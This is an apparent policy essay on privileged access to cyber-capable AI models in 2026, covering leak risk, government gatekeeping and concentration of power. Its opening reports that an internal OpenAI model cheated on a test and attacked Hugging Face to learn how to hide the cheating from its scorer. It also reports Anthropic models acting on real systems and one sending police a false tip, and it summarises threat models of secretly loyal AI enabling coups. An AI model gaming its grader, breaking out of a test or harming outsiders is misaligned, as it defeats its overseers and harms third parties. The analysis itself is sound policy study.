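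An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack. It had been cheating on the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, concluded that it attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to hide the cheating from the automatic scorer. They counted about 700 agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) in the attack.

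OpenAI was slow to notice that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its models were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

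Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model, paused some of its training and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests like these. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has subpoenaed the company over the intrusion.

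The incident counts against the claim that a capability is safest with its developer. OpenAI had stronger protections, but it used them on the products it sold and left them off in this test. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. The public version would therefore have been much safer here than the version reserved for insiders. Testers have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do without them. But the same reasoning applies to many privileged users, who get a model with fewer refusals because their work requires it.

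Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 also went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the AI Security Institute, a highly trustworthy insider, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models were off. The institute has since stopped allowing such access as standard.

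On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, from tests and everyday internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small public model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks later. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

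The false tip came from a model that anyone could use, so it provides little evidence about restricted models. But in both this case and the Hugging Face incident, a leading developer took a long time to find out what its models had done despite having complete logs, which can prevent harm only if a person or program reads them in time.

Both companies responded partly by releasing new models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This limits how many people can run into an undiscovered problem, but it can't prevent accidents that happen before any release, as most of these did. Amodei's commitment in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access is more relevant. He argued that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own,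 and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

### The holder's own use

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model was "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, producing data and other work done by agents. Meanwhile, ordinary customers were using Opus 4.6 or its successors. During the months when defenders had a head start on attackers, Anthropic's engineers also had a better tool than most of their competitors did.

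The company has a legitimate reason to use the model, since it could hardly test it properly otherwise. But this use also gives it an interest in how long the restriction lasts, which can conflict with its role in judging how dangerous the model is. Its partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access helps them find flaws that rival firms can't yet look for, so even an honest partner can gain a commercial advantage without breaking any rule.

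Some restrictions benefit both the public and the holder of the capability, so outsiders can't easily tell the motive. In June, Anthropic decided to make Fable 5 less useful for AI research without telling the affected users. This could slow dangerous progress elsewhere, but it also hinders Anthropic's rivals, while Anthropic's own researchers can still use its models for that work.

A government agency given a model to repair software may also be tempted to leave open the flaws that are useful for spying, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. The public could then lose the benefit it was promised even if nobody stole anything or disobeyed an order.

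Outsiders can't easily measure how common self-interested use is, because the holder keeps the records and often writes the rules. Embedded evaluators could check what a company does with its unreleased models, if they are allowed to report what they find. Some critics would go further and require a company to release a model publicly before using it internally.

### How likely a leak is

Suppose *n* organisations hold the capability and each has a chance *r* of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it in *W* months is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *nW* times. When *r* is small, this is very close to e^(−*nrW*), so

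*chance of at least one leak = 1 − e^(−nrW)*

Organisations that are each very reliable can together be quite likely to leak. Suppose *r* is 0.1% a month, so a typical holder would leak about once in 83 years. Over five months, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 holders, roughly the number that had Mythos Preview in April. It is 63% with 200, roughly the number after Anthropic expanded access in June.

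Wide coverage therefore conflicts with secrecy. The earlier model of repairs favoured wider access, but it ignored leaks. If a leak ends the head start at once, the expected share of flaws fixed in time becomes

*c × k/(k + nr) × (1 − e^(−(k + nr)W))*

where *c* is the share of software covered and *k* is the monthly rate of repair, which is ln(2)/3 or 0.23 if defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months.

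| Holders | Share of software covered | Monthly leak chance for each | Chance of a leak in five months | Average head start | Flaws fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 5 months | 41% |
| 200 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 5 months | 62% |
| 50 | 60% | 0.1% | 22% | 4.4 months | 37% |
| 200 | 90% | 0.1% | 63% | 3.2 months | 43% |
| 50 | 60% | 0.2% | 39% | 3.9 months | 34% |
| 200 | 90% | 0.2% | 86% | 2.2 months | 32% |

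With these inputs, the larger group does better as long as each holder's chance of a leak is below about 0.16% a month, or 2% a year. Above that, the harm from extra leaks outweighs the benefit of extra coverage. Even a 63% chance of a leak shortens the average head start by only about a third, because many leaks would come late, after defenders had done much of their fixing.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. By early September, when GLM‑5.3 was available to everyone, the Glasswing organisations had together held Mythos Preview for roughly 700 organisation-months. If the Discord group was the only leak, *r* would be about 0.14%. But a single leak is compatible with anything from 0.004% to 0.8%, and other leaks may have gone undiscovered. The known leak also came through Anthropic's contractor, so it might have happened regardless of how many partners had access.

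The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Many organisations use the same business software and contractors, so one flaw could expose dozens of them together. For a given average leak rate, this shared exposure makes the group more likely to get through the five months without a leak, but a leak that does happen would involve many holders at once. An expansion also presumably adds organisations with weaker security than the first 50, such as hospitals and water companies, so *r* may rise as *n* does.

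### Why an interface leaks less than weights

The calculation treats every leak as permanent. That is right if each holder has a copy of the weights and one copy ends up on the internet. It is too pessimistic for Project Glasswing, whose participants had no copy. An intruder who steals a participant's password can use the model until someone notices and the developer closes the account. After that, the intruder has only what the model has already produced.

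If 200 holders have access for five months and *r* is 0.1%, the expected number of leaks is one. If the developer takes two weeks on average to discover a stolen account, attackers can expect about two weeks' use of the model in total. If the participants had the weights, attackers who obtained a copy could use the model indefinitely and unmonitored.

An interface also reduces the number of places from which someone could steal the weights. If only Anthropic and the three cloud companies that offer Mythos Preview hold the weights, then *n* is 4 for this kind of theft, and at the same *r* the chance that someone steals them within five months is 2%. With 200 copies, it would again be 63%. The four companies are much more attractive targets than a regional hospital, but they spend far more on security.

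Anthropic has shown that it can switch off a model quickly. In June the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and the order also affected Mythos 5. The company then disabled both models for all customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Nobody could have carried out the order if customers had been running the models on their own machines.

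An interface also has weaknesses. A working exploit is small enough to send by email, and closing the account of the person who made it doesn't bring it back. To monitor participants, the developer has to see much of what they do, including the flaws they find in their own systems, so the monitoring logs are also worth stealing. Some defenders, such as those who protect military networks, may be unwilling to send their code to an outside company. They will ask for a copy of the model that runs on their own computers, and providing one gives up most of the protection described here.

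### Compared with what?

Advocates of privileged access have a good reply to much of this evidence. Insiders only have to be safer than the general public, because the alternative is to let anyone use the model without restriction. The developer knows a vetted user's name and employer, can log what that user does, and can take the access away. In October Anthropic replaced its single arrangement with three tiers, and security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work.

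This reply is convincing for theft and leaks, because unrestricted release amounts to a leak on the first day. Even if each of 200 holders had a 1% chance of leaking in any month, ten times the figure used above, the average head start would be about two weeks, which is short but better than none. The Discord incident looks minor compared with giving every criminal group the same model at once.

The argument is less convincing for accidents and self-interested use, because the insiders had other options besides unrestricted release. OpenAI could have run the same tests with its monitors switched on, and a company that uses its own restricted model could let outsiders inspect how it does so. Releasing the weights would have made accidents more likely, since thousands of people would then have run the model without safeguards. But the developers could have avoided their mistakes in the summer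 of 2026 at moderate cost, and the greater danger of releasing the weights doesn't excuse those mistakes.

A developer can also release a model to the public with strong safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, and then has to justify only the removal of safeguards from the privileged version. A maintainer who wants to find and patch flaws may need a model that refuses less, but seldom needs one that can act unmonitored on the open internet. Insiders could keep most of the benefit of privileged access if developers removed only the safeguards that interfere with a particular job and kept monitoring everyone, including their own staff.

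## Who is let in, who decides and how long the restriction lasts

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided which organisations received privileged access to Mythos Preview. By July outsiders could no longer tell whether the company or the White House was deciding.

### How the choice moved towards the government

All eleven outside launch partners in Project Glasswing were American. Leicht's May essay *Cut Off* describes security start-ups and allied governments searching the announcement for the privileged partners and finding only US corporations. Anthropic wrote at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best home for such projects in the medium term. Until then, Anthropic would choose the partners itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that other organisations spent the two months after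 the launch lobbying Anthropic for access.

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was admitting about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly among those given access.

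By then, the Trump administration was already starting to shape who could use the most advanced AI systems, although it had wanted to leave AI companies alone, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (1 May 2026). It had also spent months in dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified work.

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber skills to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing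 of AI models.

The draft order gave the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final version gave the government 30 days. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, asks whether 30 days is the least a review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The cut from 90 days suggests that the period was set by negotiation.

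### The June directive

Ten days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everybody.

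The concern was that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, but it says that government testers at CAISI also found the safeguards extremely strong. If the company is right about the weaker models, the directive kept very little from attackers, who could have used one of those models instead.

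Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, about 100 of them according to Quartz. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had picked its partners in April, but when the controls ended it was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to the others, including the foreign ones.

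### OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT‑5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time that the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials were to approve customers case by case, but their criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

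The preview began on 26 June. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the company scheduled the full release for 9 July, after the White House had cleared it.

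Thirteen days is too short to give defenders much of a head start. Defenders who fix half of their remaining flaws every three months would fix about 9% in 13 days. The preview also gave OpenAI and the government a chance to test the safeguards. That is a reasonable purpose, but it requires only enough partners for a good test, and the government doesn't have to decide which defenders deserve to go first.

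### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House announcement (2026) describes a system for collecting reports of flaws, avoiding duplicate scans and deciding which repairs are most urgent. The system could help maintainers who have thousands of unsorted reports, but the announcement does not cover who may use a model.

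CNBC gave a different account the same week. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's sources said the White House would use Gold Eagle to approve the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said any cooperation was voluntary. According to Quartz, the official also said that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

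The denial is accurate about the text of the June order, which gives officials no power to approve a list. The order also covers the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections, so CNBC's sources may have confused the two. But officials had approved organisations for Mythos 5 three weeks earlier. A company that has just lost its two best models for 19 days will also hesitate to ignore advice that is officially optional.

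Anthropic has since said that it shares some decisions about access with the government. In August it said it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the government. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which it enlarged in October, Anthropic and the government together review every application for the highest level of access. Anthropic mentions no such review for the lower levels, where it appears to decide alone.

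### Whether the restriction was temporary

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It kept to this, and in June it offered the model's users an upgrade to Mythos 5. But it gradually widened access, in stages, to much of what models of this class can do.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic opened | To whom | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | 8 weeks |
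| 9 June | Fable 5, which blocks cyber work that could also help attackers | The public | 9 weeks |
| 21 August | Scans of a customer's own code by Mythos 5 | Businesses on the Enterprise plan | 19 weeks |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 for defensive work | Verified organisations and individuals | 26 weeks |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 for writing exploits and testing break-ins | Approved organisations | 26 weeks |

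For most people and most purposes, the restriction lasted nine weeks, not counting the 19 days of the directive. That limited the harm of exclusion, most of which has nothing to do with hacking. The release also came sooner than readers of Anthropic's announcements could have expected. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general access.

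The spread of exploit-writing capability was supposed to make restricting it pointless. Since August, anyone has been able to download GLM‑5.3, which can build complete exploits, but the restriction remains. Anthropic lets only organisations apply to use Claude for exploit development, so a freelance researcher still can't get access.

Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5.2 is a better model than Mythos Preview, so withholding it protects a new lead over attackers. In June the company wrote that it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders", and insiders can have a permanent advantage only if each new model goes to them first. The public would then get each capability eventually but would always be waiting for the latest one. People who accepted a temporary restriction in April might reasonably want to discuss the restriction again.

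The reply also doesn't explain why the filters should still block work at the level that open-weight models have reached. Anthropic has proposed judging the seriousness of a way round a model's safeguards partly by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. If Anthropic applied the same test to its filters, it would stop blocking an ability once a downloadable model had it. It may have reasons unrelated to a head start for keeping a filter, such as not wanting to sell a criminal something he could download anyway.

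The first insiders have also kept their priority. Anthropic said in October that existing Glasswing members would move to the new programme's highest level. New applicants have to show that their work requires high-risk testing of critical systems, and running a power grid is not enough by itself.

### Whom to let in first

The June 2025 proposal for "differential access" describes three approaches to deciding who gets access, for capabilities of increasing risk. A developer that promotes access opens a low-risk capability to everyone and may pay defenders to adopt it. A developer that manages access checks who its users are and adjusts what each can do. Under "deny by default", only a few carefully vetted defenders get the capability, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

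The developer chooses between these approaches by assessing how dangerous the model is, deciding what it wants to protect, and rating each defender. The rating depends on how much other people rely on the defender and how securely the defender could use the model. As models become more capable, defenders generally have to be more mature to qualify.

That last rule produces an awkward result. The organisations best able to handle a dangerous model are mostly large firms with good security teams, and they are also the easiest to vet. A rural hospital with old equipment and one overworked technician needs more help, but is more likely to lose its password to an intruder. The proposal recognises such "low-maturity critical actors" as a separate group. It also offers four example schemes:

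- Early access and financial incentives for many companies that build security products for critical infrastructure.
- Monitored access to exploit writing for a large number of independent researchers who work on open-source software.
- A small group of the most important defenders, who test new capabilities and repair widely used software quickly.
- A service in which the owner of a very capable model, perhaps a government, keeps nearly everyone else out but uses it to test other organisations' defences for them.

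The fourth scheme avoids the hospital's problem because the hospital receives the model's results but not access to the model. Anthropic moved in this direction in August. A customer who scans code with Mythos 5 gets a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model for anything else, and Anthropic's partners are building the model into their own security products in a similar way. A thief who stole the hospital's password would still get a damaging list of the hospital's flaws, but could not use the model to attack other people.

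In June Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. This criterion favours large software suppliers, and there is a good argument for that. Suppose 100 million people rely on a supplier's software, and early access lowers its chance of a disastrous attack by one percentage point. That spares an expected one million people. Suppose also that a hospital group has two million patients and such poor security that access lowers its chance of an attack by ten points, sparing an expected 200,000. If only one place is available, the supplier should get it, even though access would reduce the hospital group's risk by ten times as many percentage points. The supplier's repairs may also protect hospitals that run its software, if they install the updates.

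But this is a reason to give the supplier access first, not to exclude the hospital group. Each extra user of a hosted model requires some computing power and vetting and adds some risk of misuse. If the benefit to the hospital group outweighs these burdens, it should have access too.

The programme of October goes some way towards this.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
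|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

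A volunteer who maintains an open-source library can apply for Defense Access with a paid account, an identity document and perhaps a live photograph. An organisation has to confirm that its staff use a second proof of identity at login and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will also have to use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys. Banks presumably do most of this already, but a small water company might have to hire someone to set it up.

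The bar for Red Team Access is much higher. A company's own team can offer a recognised security certificate, or proof that the company has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. The company must also run background checks on staff and show evidence of its testers' skill. Small testing firms have a separate route, which requires at least two certified testers, public information about their services, a year-old business registration and evidence of a recent job. These rules favour established firms, but they are public, so applicants can see what they lack. Anyone turned down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic reviews the new application too.

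The June order specifically mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help them get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". They need more than access, because a hospital that can't install the patches it already has will gain little from learning about more flaws.

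### The countries left out

Leicht expects access to the best models to stay scarce for three reasons. Developers worry about misuse and distillation, so they will demand more proof of identity and sell to fewer places. Computing power is limited, and each additional user of a leading model takes up expensive chips, unlike one of ordinary software. Finally, the US government could use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it has done with trade and intelligence.

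Five weeks after Mythos Preview's launch, he could only have been guessing about the third, but the June directive soon made it easier to believe. Users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 overnight for a reason unrelated to them. Hurel thinks the episode and the directive will increase demand for "AI sovereignty", meaning models that a country controls itself. She points to a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Lawfare adds that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of "the risk of export controls". It doubts that trust will be easy to repair, even though Washington reversed its decision.

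Few countries can afford to train a leading model, so most of those that want independence will use open-weight models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan said in June he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin. Hurel notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen family of models.

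This could undermine the head start. If excluded countries become paying customers of open-weight developers, those developers can afford to catch up sooner, and those countries' governments will be less willing to support limits on publishing weights. But the effect on the events of 2026 must have been small. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only five weeks after the directive, and it can hardly have gained much by then from customers who had given up on American models.

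Exclusion harms a country more directly when it uses software that no other country does. A ministry in Kenya benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, whether or not anyone in Kenya has access to Mythos. But Microsoft will not check Kenya's tax system for flaws, and attackers who get a similar model can. Anthropic's expansion in June reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and most of them also provide infrastructure to others. Many governments still have local software that no insider has a reason to examine.

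Chinese weights may not be a dependable alternative either. In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so the doubt is about future models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* examines what such a change would mean for AI sovereignty.

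Leicht suggests that allied countries bargain for access to frontier models. They could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access, and cut off the power if a company broke the contract. He recognises that an order like June's would override the contract, but thinks companies with expensive data centres abroad would lobby hard against one. Lobbying might deter a slow and deliberate restriction, but it would have been little use on 12 June, when Anthropic had to comply before it could argue.

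### Companies or governments as gatekeepers

The case against leaving the choice to companies is strong. A developer that gives one security firm its best model before a rival can decide which of them wins customers, and it earns money from both the privileged and the public version. It also knows less than a government about which power station matters most or which applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. People harmed by Anthropic's choice of partners have no remedy comparable to voting out a government that chooses badly.

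Anthropic objected to the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that government involvement was "super important" if it balanced safety with broad access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned that America could lose its lead if access was restricted. But several investors and executives in the same report objected mainly to case-by-case decisions and wanted rules they could plan around.

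In June the government did not offer the advantages expected of a public gatekeeper. It gave Anthropic no detailed written reasons, used a classified threshold and did not explain how it chose OpenAI's partners. The June order creates no right that can be enforced against the government in court, so a hospital or start-up could not use it to challenge being excluded. The order also lets the director of the NSA set the threshold, and the NSA has kept software flaws secret for its own use. Leicht says that if he were the NSA and had a store of zero-days, he would love to know which of them Mythos could find.

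This kind of secrecy is avoidable. Hurel compares the order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a model and test it, but sets out those powers in a published law. She worries that without a shared standard, each company negotiates with the US government alone. A company negotiating alone is easy to pressure, and it may not want to resist because being named a trusted partner is so valuable.

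She proposes that governments and developers first publish what triggers a review and what an organisation must do to count as trusted, and work out formal standards later. Her other principles come from ordinary computer security, where users get only the access a task requires, and only until the task is done. A published rule could also set when a restriction ends. For example, a developer could promise to reconsider its limits on a capability within a month after an independent tester finds an open-weight model with the same capability. The government could accept such a rule and still keep its own benchmark classified, because the AI Security Institute already publishes comparisons of open-weight and closed models.

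## The objection that the argument concentrates control, and the replies

Even if the rules for choosing insiders were published, a few organisations would hold powerful AI that others could neither use nor check. Some critics think this concentration of control is more dangerous than the attacks that restricting access is meant to prevent. Their objection has four premises.

1. Full access to a powerful model gives its holders power over everyone who has limited access or none.
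2. The holders judge for themselves how dangerous the model is and whether they deserve to be trusted with it.
3. They profit from the restriction.
4. Each new capability gives them a new reason to restrict access.

If all four are true, a series of temporary head starts could add up to permanent control. A critic can think this and still believe everything Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview in April, because a model that is too dangerous to publish can also be too dangerous to leave with its developer.

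### Full access as power

Critics raised this objection about licensing before they raised it about Mythos Preview. In 2023 a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for developers of the most capable models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool such as an AI model will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety, he argued, therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow them only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff can still retrain the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one. Howard wrote that if AI turns out to be powerful enough to threaten catastrophe, this difference in access could make a few groups stronger than any state.

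Howard also thought the restriction would fail. People who want power would bribe or blackmail employees for the weights, which are easy to copy, or spend about $100 million training their own model. This is consistent with his fear of a monopoly, because he expected the capability to spread only to people with a lot of money or few scruples, and not to the law-abiding public.

In 2026, open-weight models caught up with restricted models within months, so the public lacked access to these capabilities only briefly. As long as this continues, insiders have only a temporary advantage.

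That could change if insiders use their lead to widen it. Howard expected companies with full access to build new models faster than anyone else. If a leader is five months ahead and exclusive models let it advance 1.5 times as fast as its followers, a year later it will be eleven months ahead, measured by the followers' pace. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills stayed about the same between July and December, which is evidence that this hasn't happened yet, at least in that field.

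Howard proposed regulating how people use models and leaving development alone. He reasoned that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because OpenAI was only testing its models when they broke into another company's servers. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Toh's argument fits Howard's premise that harm comes from use better than it fits his conclusion, since a developer's internal work is also a use.

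### How a small group could seize power

The most detailed account of what insiders might do with exclusive AI is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

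- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to him. The armed forces might then adopt them after they had passed every security test, and find out too late.
- A few people in a company or a government could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers, until nobody could stop them.

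Privileged access matters mainly for the last of these. A president who fills the army with obedient machines doesn't need a monopoly on the technology. Whether a model has secret loyalties depends on who trains it, though such loyalties are harder to find if few outsiders can examine the model.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers set rules against such misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of this requires publishing model weights. The danger of a coup is therefore a good reason to have more insiders, who can check one another, and a weaker reason to give a model to everybody.

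The danger of a coup comes from future models. Mythos Preview could break into weakly defended networks, but that does not give anyone an army. It is relevant to coups because a company and a government are now practising withholding a capability, and they may do the same with a more decisive one.

### Judging one's own case

Csernatoni (2026) writes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that companies developing the most advanced AI also have considerable power to define its risks "and the terms of their scrutiny". In April, Anthropic tested its own model, decided that the public should not have it, and chose who would get access.

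Outsiders have since confirmed much of what Anthropic said about the danger, but none made a comparable check of whether the company was fit to hold the capability.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's September proposals for slowing AI all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. Amodei disputed this kind of criticism in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. In an archived copy of his reply, he writes that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers below $500 million. Karpf and Amodei both have a point, since the exemption protects start-ups, but Anthropic's closest competitors are as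 large as it is and would have to spend more than Anthropic to comply with rules it already follows.

The suspicion that developers exaggerate danger for profit goes back to GPT‑2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that some of the same people have repeated for seven years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) agrees that withholding GPT‑2 felt like theatre, because OpenAI had nothing at stake. He took Mythos Preview more seriously, since Anthropic was refusing to sell its most powerful model.

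A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer would certainly announce a real danger, but would also announce one half the time if the model were safe. After an announcement, the outsider should put the chance at 46%. If the developer would announce a danger whether or not one existed, the announcement provides no evidence and the chance stays at 30%. The outsider should then look for independent tests rather than conclude that the model is safe.

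It is also hard to tell how much restraint costs a company. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the measures to hurt Anthropic much, or they thought the benefit of a reputation for caution would outweigh the harm.

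Companies on the other side have interests too. This year NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a letter, signed by more than 150 companies, in support of open weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models.

### One attacker may be enough

The strongest reply to the objection is that a wide distribution of power can itself be catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't uninvent a technology.

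Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have kept the method secret. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder about the reason. Once the secret was out, the authorities could only have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, with constant surveillance and harsh punishments. In reality, nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

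The danger in his example comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. If *N* people have the means and each has a chance *q* of using them in a given year, then

*chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ*

If ten million people each have a one in ten million chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If defences stop 99% of attempts, that chance falls to about 1% a year, which is still 18% over twenty years. Howard argues that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use open models to create and protect. That is surely true, but when one successful attempt is enough to cause disaster, having many good people helps only if they can stop nearly all the bad ones.

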